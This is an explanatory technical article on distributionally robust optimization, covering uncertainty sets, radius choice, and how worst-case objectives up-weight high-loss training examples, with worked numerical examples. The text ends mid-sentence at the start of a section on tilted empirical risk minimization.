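# Distributionally robust optimization: worst-case training objectives and the up-weighting of high-loss data

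## What does distributionally robust optimization optimize?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method of choosing a model, or making any other decision, when nobody knows exactly which probability distribution future data will follow. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the data at hand, whereas DRO minimizes the average loss under the worst distribution in a set the designer fixes beforehand. The method was developed in operations research for problems such as deciding how much stock to order before demand is known. Machine learning researchers now use it to train models that should also work on rare kinds of input, or on data from another place or a later time.

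### From average loss to worst-case loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example. For a classifier it is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, which makes a confident mistake expensive and a confident correct answer nearly free. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $z$ for an example (an input together with its label) and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss. If examples come from a distribution $P$, the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell(\theta; Z)$ is the average loss over endlessly many draws from $P$. Since nobody has $P$ itself, ordinary training puts the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ in its place, which gives each of the $n$ training examples the probability $1/n$, and solves

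$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Its theory rests on stochastic programming, a branch of optimization from the 1950s that looks for the decision with the best average result under a given probability distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that stochastic programming treats the distribution as known, though its solutions can be sensitive to errors in it.

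Some of the error comes from the sample. A finite dataset differs from $P$ by chance, and a flexible model can overfit to those chance differences. Other error remains however large the sample grows, because the data a model is used on may follow a different distribution from the training data. This is called distribution shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists several forms of distribution shift, including covariate shift (some inputs become more common and others rarer), label shift (the same for labels) and change over time. It cites medical imaging and autonomous driving as fields where distribution shift does damage. The paper also proves that ERM's excess loss in the new environment grows at most in proportion to the distance between the old and new distributions, plus terms that do not depend on how far ERM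 guards against the shift. A matching example shows that, in general, this bound cannot be improved to slower than proportional growth.

Even without distribution shift, an average can hide uneven results. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) observes that models with strong average performance often do worse on minority groups that the dataset underrepresents. A group that makes up a tenth of the data has only a tenth of the weight in the average, so minimizing the average can leave a large loss on that group in exchange for a small improvement on the rest of the data.

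DRO replaces the single distribution with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions, the uncertainty set, and minimizes the highest expected loss that any of them produces:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \ \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta; Z).$$

Operations researchers call $\mathcal{U}$ the ambiguity set. If it contains the distribution the model encounters in use, the model's expected loss there cannot exceed the worst case that training minimized. This guarantee does not apply to distributions outside $\mathcal{U}$. If the set includes many distributions that could never occur, guarding against them can increase the model's loss on those that do.

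The formula can be read as a game in which a learner chooses $\theta$, and an adversary who sees $\theta$ then chooses the $Q$ in $\mathcal{U}$ that maximizes the expected loss. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace this reading to John von Neumann's game theory, with "nature" as the second player. Going second generally gives the adversary an advantage. But a theorem by Maurice Sion shows that the order of moves doesn't matter when both players choose from convex, compact sets and the expected loss is convex in $\theta$ (it is always linear in $Q$). The game then has an equilibrium, a pair $(\theta^*, Q^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving alone, and $\theta^*$ also minimizes the ordinary expected loss under $Q^*$. DRO therefore amounts to ordinary training on the shifted distribution $Q^*$, although finding $Q^*$ requires solving the game.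 Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks do not, so the theorem doesn't guarantee such an equilibrium for them.

Optimizing for the worst plausible distribution can make sense even when no adversary chooses the distribution, because the alternative, a weighted average over the distributions, requires a probability for each, and these are often unknown. Economists met the same problem in the Ellsberg paradox of 1961, in which many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over an urn with unknown proportions, even where the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a theory of choice on this preference, in which people rank options by their worst expected result over a set of distributions. Kuhn and his coauthors treat this theory as a theoretical foundation of DRO. It describes a coherent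 attitude to unknown probabilities but does not prove that everyone should share it.

### Two models and two groups

Suppose a dataset has two groups, one with 90% of the examples and one with 10%, and training can produce either of two models.

| | Loss on group 1 (90%) | Loss on group 2 (10%) | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.4 |

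ERM selects model A, whose average loss is lower by 0.07. A criterion based on the worst group's loss selects model B. If the losses are negative logarithms of probabilities, model A gives the correct label a probability of about 22% in the smaller group (a loss of 1.5), and model B gives it about 67% (a loss of 0.4). In the larger group, the probability is about 90% under model A and 74% under model B. Model A is therefore close to useless for the smaller group, while model B serves both groups tolerably.

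Which model is better depends on the data it will be used on and on whether only the average loss matters. If group 2 makes up a share $s$ of that data, model A's average loss is $0.1 + 1.4s$ and model B's is $0.3 + 0.1s$. The two are equal at $s = 2/13$, or about 15.4%. Model A is the better choice for anyone who is sure that group 2 will stay below that share and who cares only about the average. Model B is better for someone who worries that the share may rise, or who judges that 22% is unacceptable for anybody. DRO can express both concerns, entirely through the choice of $\mathcal{U}$.

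### What the adversary may change

**Moment sets.** The oldest uncertainty sets fix a few summary numbers of the distribution and leave the rest open. Herbert Scarf used one in 1958 in his study of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and the variance of demand, and looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution that has this mean and variance. For a vector $Z$ of unknown quantities the set is

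$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q : \mathbb{E}_Q\,Z = \mu,\ \ \mathbb{E}_Q\,ZZ^\top = M\,\},$$

which fixes the means and the covariances and lets the adversary choose any shape that agrees with them.

Fixing only the mean and variance leaves the adversary a lot of freedom. By Chebyshev's inequality, it can place up to $1/k^2$ of the probability at $k$ or more standard deviations from the mean. At two standard deviations this is 25%, against less than 5% for a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The distribution that reaches this limit consists of three isolated points, and few real quantities are distributed like that. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that the worst case in Scarf's solution likewise has only two points, and that its order size does poorly under more likely demand. They find it odd to assume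 exact knowledge of the moments and complete ignorance of everything else. In 2010, Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye relaxed the assumption of exact moments by allowing the mean and covariance to vary within bounds derived from the sample. Their paper also made the name "distributionally robust optimization" standard.

**Balls of reweighted data.** Even perfect knowledge of the moments leaves many implausible distributions in a moment set. The alternative is to start from a reference distribution, usually $\hat P_n$, and admit everything close to it. Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues did this in 2013 with f-divergences, which measure closeness through the density ratio $r(z) = dQ/dP(z)$, the factor by which $Q$ multiplies the probability of example $z$. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$,

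$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\, f(r(Z)), \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{\,Q : D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \le \rho\,\}.$$

The number $\rho$ is the radius. Setting $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence, and $f(t) = \tfrac12|t-1|$ gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ give to any event. On a training set, $Q$ is a list of weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ that sum to 1, and the condition becomes $\frac1n \sum_i f(n q_i) \le \rho$. Equal weights have divergence zero, and the divergence grows as the weights move away from $1/n$, so $\rho$ limits how far they can move.

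An adversary with a KL or chi-square ball can only change how much each training example counts. It cannot alter an image or add a new kind of patient. Gao and Kleywegt state the general rule that a KL ball excludes every distribution that gives probability to a point where the reference distribution has none. An unrestricted total variation ball lets the adversary move a share $\rho$ of the probability anywhere, including to inputs that never occurred. Ben-Tal and colleagues ruled this out by allowing only distributions on the observed points, and most later work with total variation does the same.

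The underlying idea had appeared somewhat earlier in machine learning. Bagnell's *Robust Supervised Learning* (2005) dropped the usual assumption that test data follow the training distribution and allowed the test distribution to change within a bound. Its algorithm wraps around existing supervised learning methods, so users can keep a familiar learner. The 2018 paper on uniform performance applied f-divergence balls to the same kind of problem. It defines the objective around the true data-generating distribution and then substitutes the empirical distribution, as ERM does.

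**Capped density ratios.** A simpler rule puts a ceiling on how much any example can count:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,Q : 0 \le r(z) \le 1/\alpha \ \text{ for all } z\,\}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, no example may count more than ten times its normal weight, so the adversary can move all the probability onto any tenth of the data. The worst case over this set of distributions is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), long used in finance, which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution with the highest loss. In the two-model example, if loss is constant within each group, the worst tenth under either model is group 2, and CVaR at 0.1 is 1.5 for model A and 0.4 for model B. Computing these values requires no group labels. In real data, losses vary within a group, and the worst tenth will usually include examples from more than one group.

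The link with finance goes beyond this one case. Rahimian and Mehrotra review a theorem showing that, under mild conditions, every convex and compact set of distributions yields a "coherent" risk measure, and every coherent risk measure comes from such a set. A coherent risk measure is a way of scoring uncertain losses that satisfies four axioms. One axiom, for example, is that if one loss is always at least as large as another, its score must be at least as high. Choosing an uncertainty set of this kind is therefore the same as choosing an attitude to risk, and a designer who has no opinion about distributions may still have an opinion about how much bad outcomes should count.

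**Balls of moved data.** Wasserstein distance compares distributions by the cost of turning one into the other. Imagine each distribution as a pile of sand. A plan $\gamma$ specifies how much sand travels from each place $z'$ to each place $z$, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(Q, P) = \Big( \min_{\gamma} \ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\, d(Z, Z')^p \Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{\,Q : W_p(Q, P) \le \rho\,\}.$$

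Here $d$ is a distance between examples, $p \ge 1$ is an exponent that penalizes long moves more heavily, and $\gamma$ ranges over all joint distributions with marginals $Q$ and $P$. The adversary can now change the examples themselves. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists for $n$ data points, there is one that moves each point to a location that best balances the increase in loss against the penalty for distance, and that splits at most one point between two locations.

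They illustrate the difference from f-divergences with three grayscale images: the true image, a copy that lost some contrast because it came from a poor device, and a picture so dark that few details remain. The decision maker sees only the low-contrast copy and draws a ball around its histogram of gray levels. By KL divergence, the true image is further from the copy (5.05) than the dark picture is (2.33), so any ball that includes the true image must also include the dark picture. By Wasserstein distance, the true image is closer (30.7, against 84.0 for the dark picture). KL divergence compares the two histograms at each gray level separately, so it does not account for level 100 being nearly the same shade as level 101. Wasserstein distance has this advantage only if $d$ reflects the similarity that matters. A suitable distance is obvious for gray levels but much less so for sentences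 or medical records.

**Group mixtures.** When the data come with group labels, the designer can restrict the adversary to changes in the groups' shares. With $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group $g$,

$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{\, \sum_g q_g P_g \ : \ q_g \ge 0,\ \ \sum_g q_g = 1 \,\Big\}.$$

The distribution within each group stays fixed. The worst mixture places all its weight on the group with the highest average loss, so this set gives the worst-group criterion of the example. The set has no radius, and the list of groups limits the adversary instead. If the list leaves out a division that matters, such as the hospital where a scan took place, the adversary cannot shift weight between hospitals, and the model has no protection against such a shift.

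Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suggest matching the set of distributions to the flaw in the data: a Wasserstein ball for measurement noise of limited size, a total variation ball for data with a certain fraction of outliers, and another kind of Wasserstein ball for samples from a shifted population. When several data sources inform the same decision, they use only the distributions that lie in all of the sets. This gives the adversary fewer distributions to choose from but makes the problem much harder to compute. With several Wasserstein balls in many dimensions, even deciding whether any distribution lies in all of them is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

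### What the radius stands for

A radius can cover sampling error or real shift, and the two call for different numbers.

To cover sampling error, the designer wants a set around $\hat P_n$ that contains the true distribution $P$ with high probability, say 95%. The worst-case loss over that set is an upper bound on the expected loss under $P$ with the same confidence. More data bring $\hat P_n$ closer to $P$, so the radius can shrink. Kuhn and his coauthors note that if the radius shrinks to zero while $\hat P_n$ converges to $P$, DRO ends up solving the ordinary problem under the true distribution. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a valid radius as the sum of the calibration error and the error from representing a distribution by finitely many scenarios. Both errors vanish as the calibration sample and the number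 of scenarios grow.

How fast the radius may shrink as the sample grows depends on the set. Li and colleagues recount that a general guarantee for Wasserstein balls needs a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ when the data have $d > 2$ dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many examples, and images or text have far more dimensions. Later work showed that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough for linear models and some other structured classes. Another line of work requires the ball to contain only some distribution that leads to the same best parameters as $P$, rather than $P$ itself.

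Collecting more data does not reduce real distribution shift. If a hospital trains a model on its own patients and sells it to a hospital in another country, it learns more about its own patients as records accumulate, but the distance between the two populations does not change. To cover this distance, the radius has to stay fixed as $n$ grows. Li and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees for DRO require a vanishing radius, which makes DRO a remedy for overfitting. Those guarantees do not apply to a fixed radius, so they are not evidence that the hospital's model will work abroad.

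For a fixed radius they prove a bound on the excess loss under one given target distribution $P_T$, when the training data come from $P_S$:

$$\text{excess loss} \ \le \ L \cdot \min_{Q :\, W_1(Q, P_S) \le \rho} W_1(Q, P_T) \ + \ C(\rho) \ + \ \text{terms without } \rho.$$

The constant $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change between neighboring examples. The first term is the part of the shift that the ball fails to reach, and it falls to zero once the ball contains $P_T$. The penalty $C(\rho)$ rises with the radius, because the model gives up accuracy to guard against distributions that never arrive. Past the point where the ball contains the target, a larger radius only adds to the bound. (It remains an upper bound, and the actual loss of a particular model need not follow it closely.)

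The training data can't determine the best radius $\rho$ because they contain no information about $P_T$. Li and colleagues therefore study how partial knowledge of the shift can help. They compare DRO with robust satisficing, which sets a tolerable loss instead of a radius and limits how quickly losses may grow as the distribution shifts. Their analysis favors DRO when one knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. For someone who suspects only that the data may change, choosing a radius means judging how much average performance to give up.

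In the two-model example, suppose the adversary is limited to a chi-square ball and, again, that all examples in a group have the same loss. Raising group 2's share from 0.1 to $s$ gives a divergence of $(s - 0.1)^2 / 0.09$, so the ball's radius determines the largest share the adversary can give group 2.

| Radius $\rho$ | Largest share of group 2 | Worst-case loss, model A | Worst-case loss, model B |
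|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 13% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 100% | 1.50 | 0.40 |

At radius zero, the set contains only the training distribution, so DRO is the same as ERM. DRO switches from model A to model B at a radius of about 0.032, where the adversary can just reach the 15.4% share at which the models tie. At a radius of 9 or more, the DRO objective is the worst-group loss. These radii apply only to the chi-square divergence. A KL radius of 0.1 defines a different set than a chi-square radius of 0.1, and a Wasserstein radius is in the units of whatever distance $d$ the designer chose.

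The effect of a very large radius also depends on the set. In a Wasserstein ball, the data can eventually move anywhere, and DRO becomes robust optimization, an older method that ignores probabilities and optimizes for the single worst possible outcome. Georg Pflug and colleagues proved in 2012 that if an investor uses a Wasserstein ball around past returns, then as the radius tends to infinity, the best portfolio splits the money equally among all available assets, whatever the past returns were.

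An adversary that can only reweight the training examples is more limited. At most, it can put all the weight on the one example with the highest loss, which for 1,000 examples takes a KL radius of about 6.9 or a chi-square radius of 999. In a real dataset, that example may well be mislabeled. Robust statistics, the field from which the term "distributional robustness" comes, treats such points as contamination and tries to limit their influence. Kuhn and his coauthors note that many of the field's estimators come from optimizing for the best distribution in the same kind of set, instead of the worst.

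## How does the worst case become higher weights on high-loss examples?

If only the weights on the training examples can change, the worst case for a given model is the weighting that maximizes the weighted average loss within the uncertainty set. This weighting has to be recomputed each time the model changes. How the weights depend on the loss is determined by the uncertainty set. With KL divergence they rise exponentially with the loss, with chi-square divergence they rise linearly, and with CVaR they jump from zero to a fixed maximum.

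### Density ratios on a budget

Hold the parameters $\theta$ fixed and write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$. If the density ratio is $r_i$, the example has weight $q_i = r_i/n$. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, write the adversary's problem as

$$\max_{r} \ \frac1n \sum_i r_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n \sum_i r_i = 1, \quad r_i \ge 0, \quad \frac1n \sum_i f(r_i) \le \rho.$$

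The ratios must average 1, so raising the weight on one example means lowering it on others. The last condition uses $\rho$ to limit how far the ratios can together move from 1.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price to each constraint and add the priced constraints to the objective. With a price $\eta$ on the mean and a price $\tau \ge 0$ on the budget, this gives the Lagrangian

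$$\frac1n \sum_i \big[\, r_i(\ell_i - \eta) - \tau f(r_i) \,\big] + \eta + \tau\rho.$$

The sum splits into $n$ separate problems, one for each example. Raising $r_i$ by one unit gains $\ell_i - \eta$ and costs $\tau f'(r_i)$, so at the best positive ratio the two are equal:

$$f'(r_i) = \frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\tau}.$$

Since $f$ is convex, its slope $f'$ never falls as $r_i$ rises, and a higher loss therefore calls for a higher ratio. The prices then adjust until the ratios average 1 and the budget runs out. (If the budget is large enough to put all the weight on the highest loss, some of it may be left over, and its price is zero.)

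Solving the penalized problem also solves the original one because the objective is linear, the constraints are convex, and equal weights keep the divergence strictly below its limit whenever $\rho > 0$, which satisfies Slater's condition. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) notes that the duality argument needs only Slater's condition and not a differentiable $f$, so it also covers CVaR, whose $f$ has a jump.

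In practice, many training methods fix the penalty coefficient $\tau$ instead of the radius. They choose the weights that maximize the reweighted loss minus $\tau$ times the divergence, which is the penalized form of DRO. For given losses, $\tau$ and the radius are two ways to specify the same weights, but as training changes the losses, the radius that matches a fixed $\tau$ generally changes too.

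For example, the five losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0 have a mean of 1.0, most of which comes from the last one.

### KL divergence: exponential weights

For $f(t) = t\log t$ the slope is $\log t + 1$, so the condition becomes $\log r_i = (\ell_i - \eta)/\tau - 1$. Taking exponentials, $r_i$ equals $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$ times a factor that is the same for every example. Because the ratios average 1, that factor must be one over the mean of the exponentials, and the weights are

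$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ has the name temperature. Exponentials are always positive, so no example ever loses all its weight.

The penalized objective has a simple value. Write $M$ for the mean of the $e^{\ell_j/\tau}$. Then $\log r_i = \ell_i/\tau - \log M$, and the penalty $\tau \cdot \frac1n\sum_i r_i \log r_i$ equals the reweighted loss minus $\tau \log M$. Subtracting the penalty from the reweighted loss leaves only

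$$\tau \log M = \tau \log\Big( \frac1n \sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau} \Big),$$

the log-sum-exp function, a smooth approximation to the maximum. With a fixed radius instead of a fixed temperature, the worst-case loss is the minimum of $\tau\rho + \tau\log M$ over all temperatures.

At temperature 1, the last of the five examples gets 0.91 of the weight and the reweighted loss is 3.68. At temperature 4, it gets 0.39 of the weight and the reweighted loss is 1.71. The weights change because, at temperature $\tau$, two examples whose losses differ by $\Delta$ have weights in the ratio $e^{\Delta/\tau}$. The two highest losses differ by 3.6, so the last example gets 37 times the weight of the fourth at temperature 1, but only 2.5 times at temperature 4. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label, each weight at temperature 1 is inversely proportional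 to that probability.

The penalized values are 2.48 at temperature 1 and 1.33 at temperature 4. Each is lower than the corresponding reweighted loss by the divergence penalty. Dividing that penalty by the temperature gives the radius of the KL ball that would have produced the same weights, about 1.20 at temperature 1 and 0.095 at temperature 4.

Suppose training halves all five losses. If the temperature stays at 1, the weight on the last example drops from 0.91 to 0.62, because halving the losses has the same effect as doubling the temperature. If the radius stays at 1.20 instead, the weight remains 0.91. A fixed temperature therefore weakens the adversary as the losses shrink, while a fixed radius lets it move as much weight as before. Changing the scale of the loss, for example by summing over the words of a text instead of averaging, also requires changing the temperature.

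### Chi-square divergence: linear weights

For $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ the slope is $2(t-1)$, and the condition gives $r_i = 1 + (\ell_i - \eta)/(2\tau)$. Suppose for the moment that none of these ratios is negative. They average 1 only if $\eta$ is the mean loss $\bar\ell$. Their divergence is then $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(4\tau^2)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ is the variance of the training losses. Setting it equal to $\rho$ fixes $\tau$, and the result is

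$$r_i = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell), \qquad \text{worst-case loss} = \bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The five losses have a variance of 2.26. At radius 0.25, each unit of loss above the mean adds about 0.33 to the density ratio. The last example's loss is 3 above the mean, so its ratio is 2.0 and its weight is 0.40. The worst-case loss is $1 + \sqrt{0.25 \times 2.26} = 1.75$. The same formula gives the chi-square table for the two models in the previous section.

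As the radius grows, the formula eventually gives negative weights, which the adversary cannot use. In the example this happens at a radius of 2.79, where the weight on the loss of 0.1 reaches zero. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the general solution, in which $r_i$ is proportional to $\max(\ell_i - \eta, 0)$. Examples with losses below the threshold $\eta$ get zero weight, and among the rest the weight is still linear in the loss. We can find $\eta$ by sorting the losses or with a simple search. At radius 4 the adversary can put all the weight on the last example, so the true worst case is 4.0, but the square-root formula gives 4.01, which is more than any loss in the data.

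Levy and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their definition of the chi-square divergence, as do several other papers, so the same set has half the radius under that definition that it has here.

### CVaR: equal weights on the worst share

CVaR caps the density ratio at $1/\alpha$ and imposes no other penalty. In the Lagrangian, $f(t) = 0$ for $t$ between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and $f(t) = \infty$ above. Each example contributes $r_i(\ell_i - \eta)$, which is linear in $r_i$, so the ratio that maximizes it is $1/\alpha$ if the loss is above $\eta$ and 0 if the loss is below. The cutoff $\eta$ leaves a share $\alpha$ of the data above it, and an example exactly at the cutoff takes whatever weight remains.

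At $\alpha = 40\%$ the worst share is two of the five examples, each with weight 0.5, and CVaR is $(0.4 + 4.0)/2 = 2.2$. At 30% the share is one and a half examples. The example with loss 4.0 gets the maximum weight of two thirds, the example with loss 0.4 gets the remaining third, and CVaR is 2.8.

The Lagrangian also yields another expression for the value,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_i \max(\ell_i - \eta, 0) \Big\}.$$

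With $\eta = 0.4$ this gives $0.4 + 3.6/2 = 2.2$ again. The inner maximization has become a minimization, so a learner can minimize over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together, as in ERM with one extra parameter. The jump at the cutoff makes the objective kinked. Levy and colleagues smooth it by combining the ceiling with a KL penalty of temperature $\tau$, which lowers the objective's value by at most $\tau\log(1/\alpha)$.

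| Loss | ERM | KL, temperature 1 | KL, temperature 4 | Chi-square, radius 0.25 | CVaR at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.018 | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.023 | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 4.0 | 0.200 | 0.914 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Reweighted loss | 1.00 | 3.68 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 2.20 |

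KL at temperature 4 and chi-square at radius 0.25 produce almost the same weights because $t\log t - (t-1)$ is close to $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ when $t$ is near 1. The two divergences differ much more when the weights are far from equal. CVaR gives the losses 0.4 and 4.0 the same weight, but gives 0.3 no weight. KL at temperature 1 puts nearly all the weight on a single example.

### Why the weights follow the losses during training

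The learner needs the gradient of the worst-case loss, and the worst-case weights themselves depend on $\theta$. A small change in the parameters changes the losses, and through them the weights. One might expect the gradient to need a term for the second effect. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967, in a book on allocating weapons, shows that it does not. If the losses are differentiable, the set of allowed weights is closed and bounded, and the best weights $q^*$ are unique, then

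$$\nabla_\theta \, \max_{q} \sum_i q_i\, \ell_i(\theta) = \sum_i q_i^*\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

To see why, we can freeze the weights at $q^*$ and compare the frozen objective with the true worst case as $\theta$ varies. The two are equal at the current $\theta$. At any other $\theta$ the worst case is at least as high, because the adversary could still choose $q^*$. The frozen objective therefore touches the worst case from below, and two smooth curves that touch this way have the same slope at that point. The argument doesn't require convex losses, so it also applies to neural networks. It also covers the penalized form if the penalty on the weights doesn't depend directly on $\theta$.

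A training step therefore consists of computing the losses, computing the weights from them, and taking an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss with the weights held constant. The next step computes new weights. In the KL example at temperature 1, the last example contributes its gradient with weight 0.91 instead of 0.20. If training brings its loss down from 4.0 to 2.0 and the other four losses stay put, its weight falls to 0.59. Keeping the original weights throughout would be fixed reweighting, a different method. (Weights computed from a small batch are also only estimates of the weights for the full dataset.)

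Holding the weights constant matters in code because automatic differentiation software also differentiates the formula for the weights by default. Someone who computes the KL weights, multiplies them by the losses and differentiates the result is then minimizing the reweighted loss of 3.68 instead of the penalized value of 2.48. The gradient of the reweighted loss multiplies $\nabla\ell_i$ by $q_i\big(1 + (\ell_i - 3.68)/\tau\big)$. At temperature 1, this factor is negative for the four easy examples, so a gradient step would push their losses up. Differentiating the log-sum-exp formula avoids the problem because its derivative is exactly the weighted sum in Danskin's theorem.

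When two examples tie at the CVaR cutoff, more than one set of weights gives the worst case. The objective has a kink there, and for convex losses any of these weightings gives a valid subgradient, which takes the place of the gradient. If the loss of 4.0 fell to 0.25, that example would drop out of the worst 40% and its weight would go from 0.5 to zero.

At the point where training stops, the weights can also be described as a change of loss function. For models with a single real-valued output, such as binary classifiers, Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point of f-divergence DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, one whose slope grows faster as the original loss rises. For penalized KL, this follows because minimizing $\tau\log M$ is the same as minimizing $M$, the average of $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. With the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is positive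 for a correct prediction and grows with the model's confidence, setting the temperature $\tau$ to 1 turns DRO into ERM with the loss $1 + e^{-m}$. Apart from the constant, this is the exponential loss used in boosting. The equivalence does not establish whether a steeper loss makes a classifier more robust to distribution shift.

### DRO as a penalty on variance

The chi-square formula adds a multiple of the losses' standard deviation to their mean. If two models have the same mean loss, the DRO objective is therefore lower for the one with more even losses. A model with a somewhat higher mean can also have a lower objective if its losses vary less. For example, a model with a loss of 1.2 on all five examples has a higher mean than the original model but no variance, and its objective is lower at any chi-square radius above about 0.018.

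Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, reached this result from the opposite direction. They wanted to penalize variance and used DRO to do it. Their starting point was a family of bounds which state that, with high probability and for all parameters at once, the true expected loss is at most

$$\text{average training loss} + C_1 \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{n}} + \frac{C_2}{n}.$$

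ERM minimizes only the first term. A model with a slightly higher training loss and a much lower variance may have the better bound, which suggests minimizing the first two terms together. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil had already proposed this, but the combined objective is generally not convex even when the loss is. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate the problem with the loss $|\theta - X|$, where $X$ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. As a function of $\theta$, the standard deviation of this loss has several local minima. By contrast, the worst-case loss over a set of weightings is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of convex functions.

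The two objectives are equal only under a condition. No weight in the chi-square solution may be negative, and the smallest weight belongs to the smallest loss, so the condition is

$$\rho \ \le \ \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{(\bar\ell - \ell_{\min})^2}.$$

The condition depends on how far the lowest loss is below the mean, relative to the spread. If 99 of 100 examples have a loss of 0 and one has a loss of 1, the mean is 0.01 and the condition holds up to radius 99. At that radius all the weight is on the one hard example and a larger radius has no further effect, so the formula is exact at every radius up to that point. If instead 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 0, the condition fails above radius 0.0101. The variance formula therefore works well when a few examples are much harder than the rest, but badly when a few are much easier.

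Duchi and Namkoong use a radius that shrinks as the sample grows, $c/n$ in the notation here. The penalty is then $\sqrt{c\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/n}$, which has the same form as the second term in the bound. They prove that if the losses lie in an interval of width $B$, the variance formula is never below the true worst case and exceeds it by at most $cB/n$. The condition for exact equality becomes $n \ge c\,(\bar\ell - \ell_{\min})^2/\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$, which a large enough sample will satisfy unless the variance is close to zero. With a fixed radius, more data does not help satisfy the condition, and whether the formula holds depends on the distribution of the losses.

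Where the condition fails, the robust objective behaves better than the variance penalty. The derivative of $\bar\ell + \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$ with respect to one loss is the weight in the linear formula. If that weight is negative, the penalized objective falls when the loss on an easy example rises, so training would make good predictions worse to reduce the variance. DRO sets the weight to zero instead, so at worst it ignores the example. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) describes the robust objective as a coherent risk measure that penalizes only downside risk, whereas the plain variance penalty is in general neither convex nor coherent. The penalty is convex when the loss is linear in the decision, as in Harry Markowitz's classical portfolio problem, where an investor trades expected return against variance.

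The benefit of the penalty depends on the problem. Duchi and Namkoong, who study sampling error rather than distribution shift, construct an example in which the excess loss of the robust solution shrinks at the rate $\log n / n$, while that of ERM shrinks at only $1/\sqrt n$. The advantage arises when some parameters have low expected loss and low variance, because ERM's objective does not include the variance. In classical estimation problems with a correctly specified model, ERM is already as efficient as possible in large samples, and the robust solution adds a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$.

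### Tilted empirical risk minimization

Penalized KL DRO has a second name in machine learning. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, propose the objective

$$\frac1t \log\Big( \frac1n \sum_i e^{t\,\ell_i(\theta)} \Big)$$

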